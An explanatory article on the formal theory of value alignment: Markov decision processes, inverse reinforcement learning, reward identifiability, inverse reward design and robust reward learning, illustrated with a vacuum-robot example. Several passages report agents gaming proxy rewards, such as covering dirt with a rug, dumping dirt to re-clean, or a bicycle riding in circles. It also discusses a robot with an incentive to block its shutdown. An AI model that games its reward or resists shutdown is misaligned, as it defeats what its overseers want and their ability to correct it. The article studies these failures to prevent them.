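# Provably value-aligned agents: formal models, reward-learning algorithms and proofs of safety in toy domains

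## Agents, rewards and what a proof of alignment says

A provably value-aligned agent is an artificial agent whose behaviour has been proved, not just observed in trials, to serve what a person or designer wants. Most of these agents are mathematical objects. Researchers describe a small world completely, specify how the agent chooses its actions and learns about human wishes, and then derive what it will do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the worry behind this work to Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who build a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure of the purpose they put into it.

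Nearly all the proofs use the same few tools from the theory of sequential decisions. The example of a robot vacuum cleaner with one pile of dirt is enough to introduce them.

### States, policies and value

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of acting over time. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and a reward function r(s, a). Most models in this field add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent sees the state s, takes an action a and collects the reward, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

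The vacuum robot's world has two states, dirty floor and clean floor. The robot can clean, dump the dirt back out, or wait, and each action works every time.

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP it needs no memory: Belomestny and colleagues note that some policy that looks only at the current state is always among the best. The value of a policy from a state s is the expected sum of the discounted rewards it earns from there:

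V(π, s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Discounting keeps the endless sum of rewards finite and gives the problem an effective length of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about ten when γ = 0.9.

Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 each time it cleans. A robot that cleans once and then waits receives 1. A robot that keeps alternating between cleaning and dumping receives 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. No policy receives more, because the robot can clean only when there is dirt and must spend a step putting it back. This argument is a complete proof that alternating is optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the example to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook.

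The designer wanted a clean floor. The reward for that goal is 1 for every step that ends with the floor clean, and under this reward the order of the two policies reverses.

| Policy, starting from a dirty floor | 1 per act of cleaning | 1 per step with a clean floor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean once, then wait | 1 | 10 |
| Clean and dump in alternation | 5.26 | 5.26 |

The right-hand column gives the *true reward*, the reward function that expresses what the human or designer wants. The middle column gives the *proxy reward*, the reward function somebody wrote down or measured instead.

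A crude proxy reward can still be harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) illustrates this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy reward is 1 for each room. Any set of rooms with a higher proxy reward then also has a higher true reward. If the kitchen's true reward rises to 3, this no longer holds, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen (2 versus 1) but less true reward (2.5 versus 3). So whether a proxy is safe depends on the exact true rewards, which a designer using a proxy may not know.

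Learning algorithms do find such gaps. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, which earns the true reward, or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor rewards both equally. Osei trained a small neural network on the sensor's reward for 500 episodes. The trained policy covered dirt twice and delivered none to the bin.

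### Belief and regret

So far the robot sees everything that matters. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it does not: part of the state is hidden, and the agent receives only observations that depend on it. What it can keep is a belief b, a probability distribution over what it cannot observe. *Speeding Up the Convergence of Value Iteration* (2011) gives the standard result that a belief summarises everything the agent's past observations and actions reveal about the current state, so a policy can map beliefs to actions. When the hidden part s never changes, an observation o after action a shifts the belief by Bayes' rule:

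b′(s) = b(s) P(o | s, a) / Σ b(z) P(o | z, a), summing over all hidden possibilities z

To model alignment, theorists put the human's reward function into the hidden part of the state, so the robot has a belief about what the person wants. Suppose the robot gives probability ½ to each column of the table and does not observe the reward as it works. Cleaning once is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 and alternating is worth 5.26 under either column, so the robot should clean once.

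Regret measures what the missing knowledge costs. It is the true reward an agent forgoes compared with the best policy chosen with full knowledge:

Regret(π) = (value of the best policy for someone who knows the hidden part) − V(π)

*Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) averages both terms over the belief. A robot that knew which column applied would get ½ × 10 + ½ × 5.26 = 7.63 on average, so the uncertain robot that cleans once has a regret of 2.13. The robot certain of the wrong column has a regret of 4.74, because it alternates for an owner who wants a clean floor.

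### Evidence from a person who makes mistakes

To improve its belief the robot needs evidence about the owner. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In its plain form the observer assumes that the behaviour is optimal, and people's behaviour often is not. The usual repair is the Boltzmann-rational human, who chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Then

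P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, c)), summing over all available actions c

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that choices are uniformly random when the constant β is 0 and approach perfection as β goes to infinity.

Suppose the owner takes the robot's controls when the floor is already clean, and chooses to wait rather than dump. If the owner wants a clean floor, waiting has Q = 10 and dumping has Q = 9. If the owner instead values acts of cleaning, waiting has Q = 4.26 and dumping has Q = 4.74. With β = 1, the owner would wait with probability 0.73 under the clean-floor reward and 0.38 under the other, so Bayes' rule raises the robot's belief in the clean-floor reward from 0.5 to 0.66. With β = 5, the same choice raises it to 0.92, and with β = 0 it stays at 0.5. The strength of the inference therefore depends on β, a number describing the owner that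 somebody has to supply.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential form from a model of a person who settles for a good enough result. Among all the choice patterns that reach a given average reward, the Boltzmann pattern has maximum entropy, which means it adds no further assumptions. The paper concludes that this is bounded rationality. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) fairly objects that a perfectly Boltzmann person would have to know every action value exactly to err in the right proportions. The two points are compatible, because the formula describes how often a satisficer might fail to choose the best action but leaves out the difficulty of working out the values, which is a large part of why real people err.

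The formula also treats mistakes as random noise, though many are systematic. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) describe the Boltzmann model as still standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to tune language models on people's comparisons of answers. With two options, the model reduces to a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. Their example of a violation is the Linda problem, in which most people judge "bank teller and active feminist" more probable than "bank teller". Collecting more answers of the same kind will not average this error away. Chan and colleagues simulated people with such systematic biases and found that an observer who modelled them as noisy could end up worse off than one who ignored their behaviour and kept its prior belief. But when the observer had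 the right model of the bias, some biased people revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational people would. This is possible because a perfect optimiser picks the best action however small its advantage, while an imperfect one's errors can indicate how large that advantage is.

### Specifying, learning and acting

The vacuum example combines three tasks that a proof must treat separately: specifying what counts as good, having the agent learn it from evidence if nobody can write it down, and having the agent act on it. An agent can know what is good without acting on it. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with evolution. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, yet they use contraceptives.

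Soares and Fallenstein, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divide the problem slightly differently. They treat value learning as a way to specify goals and list cooperation with correction as a separate challenge. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) likewise separates choosing the right objective from avoiding harm when the objective is imperfect. Correction belongs under acting here because it concerns what an agent does while its reward may be wrong.

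Specification, learning and acting differ in how much can be proved about them. No theorem can establish that the owner wants a clean floor, so every proof takes this fact about the owner as a premise. For specification, mathematicians can show that a certain reward makes every optimal policy respect given moral values, but only if those values are already stated in formal terms. For learning, they can show that the agent's belief converges to the true reward, provided the model of the human is right and the prior gives the true reward some weight. Bayes' rule multiplies by b(s), so a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the owner does. Acting is the easiest task to prove results about, because the agent's best behaviour can be calculated once the reward and the world are fixed.

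Osei's gridworld has a theorem of this last sort, small enough to inspect whole. Define a cost of 1 for each patch of dirt the robot covers, and 1 more if it ends the episode still carrying dirt. Then, for every policy and every episode,

total proxy gain = true reward + cost

The proof checks the three possible outcomes for each patch the robot deals with (covered, delivered or still in its grip) and shows that the two sides match in each. A hard cap K on the cost therefore guarantees a true reward of at least the proxy gain minus K, regardless of how the robot learned its policy. The guarantee is limited because Osei knew the true objective and designed the cost around the cheats possible in this grid. A robot that never moves also satisfies the bound, with zero on both sides. The experiments used a fixed penalty instead of the cap and added demonstrations of cleaning without cheating.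 The resulting policy covered nothing, delivered two of the four patches and finished with a third undelivered.

### What "idealized" assumes

Most of the theorems concern an *idealized agent*, one that optimises and updates its beliefs exactly, however much computation that takes. Hirling and colleagues say that directly computing an optimal policy is infeasible for partially observable problems in general, and they study two biased coins partly because that case is simple enough to solve. Theorists often also assume that the agent knows the dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities. Classical MDP theory makes this assumption, whereas in reinforcement learning, as Belomestny and colleagues describe it, the agent has to discover them by interaction.

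The notation also hides the assumption that the agent stands outside its world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that traditional models of rational action cleanly separate agent and environment, so the agent can model the environment in every detail and never needs to reason about its own parts. The vacuum robot's memory is not part of the environment in its MDP, and nothing there can unplug the robot unless the theorist adds that possibility. The extreme case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's design for an agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that theorems about such agents assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called realizability, and that the agent is far larger than the world it acts in.

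Theorists accept all this because they think someone who cannot say how to solve a problem with an arbitrarily large computer does not yet understand the problem. MIRI (2015) illustrated this with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly, given unlimited computing, by searching the tree of possible moves. No one could run it, and 46 years passed before Deep Blue beat the world champion, but practical programs went on to approximate its search of the game tree.

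Chess makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the rules of chess describe the game completely. MIRI's own cautionary example gives proofs less support. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator circuit, and one solution used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio that picked up a nearby computer's signal. MIRI cites the case to argue against relying on testing, since trials on a simulated board without radio waves would not have revealed this behavior, but a theorem about that simulated board would not have revealed it either.

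In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) remarks that existing theoretical frameworks for alignment are understandably tailored to particular toy scenarios so that their designers can prove something. Nayebi instead uses idealization to identify limits, reasoning that if a task is intractable even for ideal agents, weaker agents in messier conditions should not be expected to manage it. Negative results therefore tend to generalize beyond toy domains, while positive results carry over only where their assumptions hold.

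### Four kinds of guarantee

"Provably aligned" covers several different conclusions. One is that the desired behaviour is optimal or, when a human and a robot both act, that it is an equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing policy alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove results about the best pair of policies in an assistance game, where the human and robot share a reward function that only the human knows. They add that this pair is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly beforehand, which is a demanding assumption. A policy can also be optimal for a badly chosen reward, as the dumping robot's is.

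Another guarantee is vanishing regret, which means that the agent's average loss per step shrinks towards zero as it learns. Here theorists usually drop the discount and count steps equally. If the vacuum robot starts on a dirty floor, alternates for its first 20 steps, then cleans once more and waits, it loses 10 units of true reward, or 0.01 per step over a thousand steps. Hirling and colleagues show that regret depends heavily on the structure of the problem, even with only two coins. Their method's total regret stays bounded when what the agent learns about one coin carries over to the other, but grows with the logarithm of the horizon when one coin is known to be fair. Average regret vanishes in both cases, but this doesn't limit how bad the early mistakes can be.

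Indifference to interference is a narrower property, which an agent has if it has no reason to meddle with people's control over it. Soares and Fallenstein pose this as the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button and has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. An alternating vacuum robot that faces a dirty floor would lose 5.26 if its owner switched it off, so it fails this condition if its world contains a way to block the switch. Meeting the condition also doesn't ensure that a robot cleans well.

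Finally, a theorem can show that any agent that passes a given test has values close enough to the human's, either with certainty or with high probability. For example, a tester could place the robot on a clean floor and observe whether it waits or dumps. One observation is enough if the two policies in the table are the only ones the robot could have. But if it could have any policy, including one that waits for a hundred steps and then dumps, no fixed number of observations is enough, and the tester needs either a restriction on the possible policies or some access to the robot's preferences besides its behaviour.

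## Inferring a reward function from behaviour or from a stated reward

An observer can try to infer a vacuum robot's reward from whether it waits or dumps, and a robot can try to infer its owner's reward in the same way. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave this problem its standard mathematical form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward to pursue. Alignment researchers care mostly about the second use. A robot that only copies its owner doesn't know what to do in a situation it never saw the owner handle, but one that has recovered the owner's reward can work it out.

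### Rewards that fit the behaviour

Suppose the observer knows the transition probabilities and sees the whole policy, one action for every state. A reward explains that policy if no change of action, in any state, would do better. When rewards depend only on the state, Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write Ng and Russell's condition as

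(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every state i and every alternative action a

R is the list of state rewards, and P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under the observed policy. P₁(i) and Pₐ(i) are the probabilities of reaching each next state from state i under the observed action and the alternative, respectively. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of the observed policy from each state, so the condition requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high under the observed action as under the alternative.

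In the vacuum world, for example, an owner at the controls cleans a dirty floor and leaves a clean one alone, when they could have left the dirt or dumped more. Both conditions then reduce to R(clean) ≥ R(dirty). Rewards of 1 for clean and 0 for dirty satisfy this, as do 5 and −3, or 0 and 0. The all-zero reward fits any behaviour, because every policy earns the same total and the observed one is therefore optimal. Excluding it does not help much, since any other constant reward, such as 7 and 7, has the same effect.

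Ng and Russell picked one reward from the set by a rule of thumb. Their linear programme maximises the gap between the observed action and the next best one, summed over states, minus a penalty λ on the size of the rewards, and it caps each reward. With a cap of 1 and λ = 1, the vacuum example gives +1 for a clean floor and −1 for a dirty one. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the gap and the result is again the all-zero reward. These criteria are there to make the solution unique, as Komanduru and Honorio point out, and the owner's behaviour offers no support for them.

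The result also depends on which rewards the observer considers. If the owner alternates between cleaning and dumping, the two conditions become R(clean) ≥ R(dirty) and R(dirty) ≥ R(clean), so only equal rewards fit. The observer would conclude that the owner doesn't care about anything, even though a reward for the act of cleaning would explain the behaviour. Komanduru and Honorio show that such borderline cases, in which no reward makes the observed policy strictly best, would take infinitely many samples to solve if the observer had to estimate the transition probabilities. When some reward does make the policy strictly best, the number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Their theorem then guarantees a reward under which the observed policy is optimal, but this reward may still differ from the owner's.

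### Weighing rewards by how well they predict choices

Bayesian IRL keeps all the candidate rewards and gives each a probability. The observer starts with a prior P(R). For each candidate it solves the MDP to get the action values Q, and then it applies Bayes' rule, using the Boltzmann formula for the probability of each choice:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × the product, over observed choices (s, a), of exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, c))

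The all-zero reward loses its privilege here. It predicts random behaviour, so any orderly sequence of choices counts against it.

Take a robot that has to learn whether its owner likes coffee or tea. It gives each hypothesis a probability of 50%. The preferred drink is worth 1, the other is worth 0, and β = 2. An owner who likes coffee picks it with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, and an owner who likes tea picks coffee with probability 0.12. The owner picks coffee. The robot's belief that the owner likes coffee becomes

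0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

Each coffee multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, and each tea divides them by the same amount. A second coffee raises the belief to 98%. Seven coffees and three teas leave it at 99.97%, which should look suspicious because both hypotheses predict fewer choices of the less-liked drink. A third hypothesis is that the owner likes coffee only a little, with a gap in value of 0.42. It predicts coffee 70% of the time and makes the ten choices about three times as likely as a strong liking does.

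The robot can infer the strength of a preference from such lapses only if it knows β, because the choices depend on β multiplied by the gap in value. A gap of 0.84 with β = 1 gives the same choice probabilities as a gap of 0.42 with β = 2. The formula also assumes that the owner chooses a drink only to drink it. If the owner picks coffee to teach the robot something, the robot needs a different model, which assistance games provide.

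### What behaviour leaves open

With unlimited data the robot would know the owner's policy exactly, and some ambiguity would remain. Multiplying every reward by 3 leaves optimal behaviour as it was. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell found a much larger family of such changes in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and add the discounted gain in potential to the reward for each step:

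R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. It never changes which policies are optimal, and the reason is visible if one adds up the extra terms along a path:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, so every policy's value from s₀ shifts by the same amount and the ranking of the policies does not change.

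In the vacuum world, give a clean floor a potential of 10 and a dirty floor 0, with γ = 0.9.

| Step | Clean-floor reward | The same reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Clean a dirty floor | 1 | 10 |
| Leave a clean floor alone | 1 | 0 |
| Dump dirt on a clean floor | 0 | −10 |
| Leave a dirty floor alone | 0 | 0 |

The middle column describes someone who enjoys a clean floor. The right-hand column could describe the contract of a cleaner who is paid per job and fined for making a mess. Starting from a dirty floor, cleaning once earns 10 and alternating between cleaning and making a mess earns 5.26 under either column, so no amount of observation in this house can distinguish the two rewards. The table also shows that the reward of 1 per act of cleaning was flawed because it included the payment but not the fine.

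Klassen (2016) illustrates the same lesson with a bicycle in lecture slides on the 1999 paper. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction, which makes riding in circles the best policy. This happened in a 1998 experiment, when a simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres because its programmers had rewarded it for moving towards the goal but had not penalised it for moving away. The incentive disappears if the 3 points depend on position, so that riding back loses what riding forward gained. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any change to the reward other than rescaling or this kind of shaping can make the wrong policy optimal in some MDP.

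How much ambiguity remains depends on the kind of behaviour the robot sees. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) characterises this ambiguity for a range of data sources, assuming infinite data. An optimal policy leaves the most ambiguity, because it shows which action is best but not how close the others came. A Boltzmann-rational policy with known β leaves open only potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The latter moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Rescaling can be detected, for the reason the coffee example showed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving a similar result, that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in their models of noisy choice.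 *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends such results beyond finite sets of states and actions.

### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity about the owner's reward is harmless if the robot will only take over the owner's job in the owner's house. All the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational owner's behaviour have the same optimal policies there, so the robot can use any of them. More generally, Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as acceptable when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result for the task at hand. By that test, most data sources are good enough for planning in an unchanged environment. Noise-free comparisons between pairs of trajectories are an exception because they give only a ranking, and a robot choosing between gambles needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

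A reward inferred from behaviour can fail when the dynamics change. Suppose the owner gets a dog that dirties a clean floor whenever the robot waits, but stays away if the robot keeps its brush running. Before the dog arrived, waiting on a clean floor never led to a dirty one, so the owner's behaviour did not constrain the reward for that transition. A learner might have set it to 0, −10 or +100. If it chose +100, the robot now maximises its learned reward by waiting for the dog to dirty the floor.

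Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the transition probabilities have changed, however slightly. For any set of expected rewards for the affected actions, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and produces exactly those values in the new environment. The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on the state an action leads to. Forbidding this dependence eliminates redistribution, but shaping then no longer carries over safely, because the expected change in potential after an action depends on the old dynamics.

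*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives an extreme case in which, under a close relative of the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of the observed policy, log π(a | s), is itself a reward that reproduces the behaviour. For someone who walks to a café each morning, this substitute rewards each turning taken, regardless of where the café is. It produces the same route as the real reward for reaching the café until roadworks block the street. The real reward then favours a detour, while the substitute still favours the old turning.

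The natural remedy is to watch the person in more than one environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity when the person chooses noisily. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 proof guarantees transfer even when the reward is not fully determined, provided the transition matrices of the training environments are linearly independent.

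### Telling goals from mistakes

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. Without it, observing the person in more environments, however many, is not guaranteed to identify their reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a "planner", a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill and bias. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Even if the observer knows π perfectly, it can't rule out any reward, because there is a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann add, relying on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, that whatever a robot with only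 this information does, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

Suppose the owner always picks coffee. Besides the obvious explanation, these fit just as well:

- The owner wants nothing and picks coffee out of habit. The reward is zero and the planner ignores it.
- The owner is perfectly rational and wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for the observed action and 0 for any other.
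- The owner hates every action they take and is perfectly *anti*-rational, always choosing the worst option.

If a planner and a reward function correctly explain an agent's behaviour, then the opposite reward, paired with a planner that pursues the opposite of the reward it receives, produces the same behaviour, because the two reversals cancel.

People usually rule out silly hypotheses that fit the data by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation. Their argument against relying on simplicity is partly proved and partly conjectured. Any explanation that fits the data contains the policy π, since running p on R outputs π, so no such explanation can be much shorter than π. Each of the three explanations in the list adds only a few lines of code to π, so they are all about as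 short as possible. The mirror image adds little more than two minus signs to the original, so the two are about the same length.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the correct explanation is much longer than the silly ones. It has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, including why an irrelevant number (the last digits of a social security number, in one experiment) affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle which choices count as rational, although people disagree about this and some change their minds when they hear an argument. They argue that none of this can be inferred from the policy, and that the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality suggests no short description exists. They offer this as evidence, not proof, partly because anyone who could formalise a "reasonable" explanation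 would have nearly solved the problem.

The proved part also has a weakness. "About as short" means equal in length up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and a standard simplicity prior halves the probability with every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference changes the probability by a factor of about a thousand. One language could therefore strongly favour the correct explanation over its mirror image, while another could favour the mirror image. Simplicity gives no reason to choose between languages, so the robot's idea of its owner's goals would depend on an arbitrary choice.

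Their own reply is that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone cannot supply. The coffee calculation shows how much the result depends on these assumptions. Suppose the robot thinks β is equally likely to be 2 or −2, where a negative β means that the owner usually picks the worse drink. Its belief that the owner prefers coffee then stays at 50% whether it sees one coffee or a thousand. If it starts out 95% sure that β is positive, one coffee raises that belief to 84%, and further coffees move it towards 95%, the limit set by the assumption about rationality, but never past it.

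Few people would dispute that someone who orders coffee every day probably likes coffee. People constantly make such judgements about one another and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share assumptions beyond simplicity. It is hard to find assumptions that are weak enough to be true but still strong enough to be useful. One promising attempt they mention starts with a model of the planner that is close to noisily rational, then adapts it to the biases in the data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats wrong behavioural models and ambiguous rewards together, since a real robot will face both.

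### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inference is still useful when designers give a robot a reward function outright, as they usually do, because a fallible person wrote that function in a particular setting. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, using dirt paths where possible and crossing grass if it must. She tests it on dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't mention.

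The method assumes that Alice's reward produces good behaviour *in the environment she had in mind*. Describe each trajectory by a list of features φ, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava cells it crosses, and let the reward be a weighted sum w · φ. Let φ(v) be the features that the robot collects on average when it optimises weights v in the training environment. Alice, whose true weights are w, writes the proxy weights v with probability proportional to exp(βw · φ(v)). This is the Boltzmann model again, applied to the choice of a reward instead of the choice of a drink. Bayes' rule turns it round:

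P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(βw · φ(v)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = ∫ exp(βw · φ(u)) du over all the weights u that Alice could have written

Without Z(w), the robot would favour weights that make *all* behaviour look good. Z(w) corrects for this by comparing Alice's proxy with the other proxies she might have written. It also makes the calculation hard, because finding φ(u) for each u in the integral requires solving a planning problem, and the integral must be recomputed for every candidate w.

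Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first samples a limited number of proxies and adds up their terms. The second replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over trajectories, which turns the problem into ordinary IRL. The robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's reward, then infers a reward as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour. The more it trusts Alice as a designer, the larger β is.

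The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ(u) is zero for every proxy u. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero wherever it appears, including in Z(w). If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, its posterior equals its prior. The robot stays as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw Alice's reward, which doesn't mention lava. A robot that read the reward literally would take the omission to mean that lava is harmless.

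A robot that maximises expected reward may enter the lava even when it is uncertain about the lava's weight. If a shortcut across one lava cell saves 2 points, and the weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, the average weight is 0 and the robot takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a risk-averse planner, which draws a set of weights from the posterior and picks the trajectory with the highest worst-case reward across them. In the worst case, the shortcut scores 8 points less than going round, so the robot goes round.

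Unlike expected-reward planning, this planner needs a reference point that counts as zero. Adding the same constant to every trajectory's features doesn't change which plan has the highest average reward, but it can change which case is worst. In pilot runs, the best of three candidate reference points was the average feature count from training, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour similar to its behaviour in training. Taking the worst weights separately at each time step also worked better than taking them once for the whole trajectory. A single sample then only has to capture how bad one type of terrain could be, instead of all of them.

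The test bed, called Lavaland, is a gridworld with movement in four directions. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The measure was the fraction of runs in which the robot touched lava, against a baseline robot that took the proxy literally. There were four versions:

| Version | What the robot senses | What goes wrong at test time |
|---|---|---|
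| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, lava included | The proxy never had to get the lava weight right |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no lava indicator | A reward fitted to 1,000 examples of safe terrain gives lava an arbitrary score |
| Classifier features | The output of a terrain classifier | The classifier mistakes some lava for the target |

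In the last two versions, the proxy reward was meant to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their robot touched lava less often than one that took the proxy literally, both when it had a lava indicator and when it had to reason from raw observations. In the reward-hacking version, it headed for the target on which both sensors agreed. Every method did much worse with classifier features, because once a classifier has labelled a patch of lava as the target, most of the evidence that the patch is unusual is lost.

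These results are experimental, and the paper proves very little about safety. Its one proposition is that shifting all the training features by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged. The robot's caution also depends on the prior. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum of them would express Alice's wishes, in which case inference over those sums could not find the right reward function. The planner avoids anything unfamiliar, even something good such as an unexpected pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will eventually have to ask. The assumption that Alice is a competent designer (a positive β) is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, though a fairly safe one if she has tested her robot.

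### Acting well for every reward that fits

The risk-averse planner guards against a handful of sampled rewards. A robot can also guard against every reward that fits the evidence, without any prior. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) builds a general framework on this idea. Each piece of feedback, such as a demonstration or a comparison between two trajectories, limits the true reward to some set, and the intersection of these sets is the *feasible set*. A loss L(r, x) measures how bad output x would be for the robot's intended use of the reward if the true reward were r. The robot should choose the x whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest.

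That smallest worst-case loss lets Lazzati and Metelli measure the damage the ambiguity could do, while Skalse and colleagues can determine only whether the ambiguity is acceptable. If the loss is too large, the robot needs more feedback. The usual practice of picking any reward that fits and optimising it doesn't show when more feedback is needed.

An older method is robust in the same way. If rewards are weighted sums of features, a robot that matches the expert's expected features gets the same expected reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng used this in 2004 to imitate an expert without identifying the reward. However, the robot does only as well as the expert, and only in the expert's own environment.

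Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, has the narrower task of estimating how much a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the largest and smallest values of this preference among feasible rewards, M and m, and reports the midpoint, (M + m)/2. The midpoint's worst-case error is (M − m)/2. They prove that with high probability the algorithm comes within any chosen ε of that error, and that the data and computing it needs grow polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires at least one reward to satisfy all the feedback by some margin.

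In one example, a woman called Alice assigns values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to the balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road. Without access to these values, Rob-ReL must use six pieces of feedback to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The feasible rewards allow anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. This is half the worst-case error of 1.64 from picking an arbitrary feasible reward. But the interval includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which way Alice would rather steer.

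*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs the feasible set of reward functions from several demonstrators, none of whom has to be optimal. It proves that adding demonstrators can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and it gives conditions for recovering the reward. The paper includes experiments in a gridworld and in fine-tuning a language model.

All these guarantees assume that the feasible set contains the true reward, and whether it does depends on the model of the person. Lazzati and Metelli, for example, assume that a flawed expert's return falls short of the best possible by at most a stated amount. If the learner drops such limits and admits Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror images, then every reward that favours steering right has an equally feasible counterpart that favours steering left by the same margin. The interval becomes symmetric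 about zero, so the robust estimate is zero however much feedback Alice gives.

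## Assistance games: a robot that serves a reward function it cannot see

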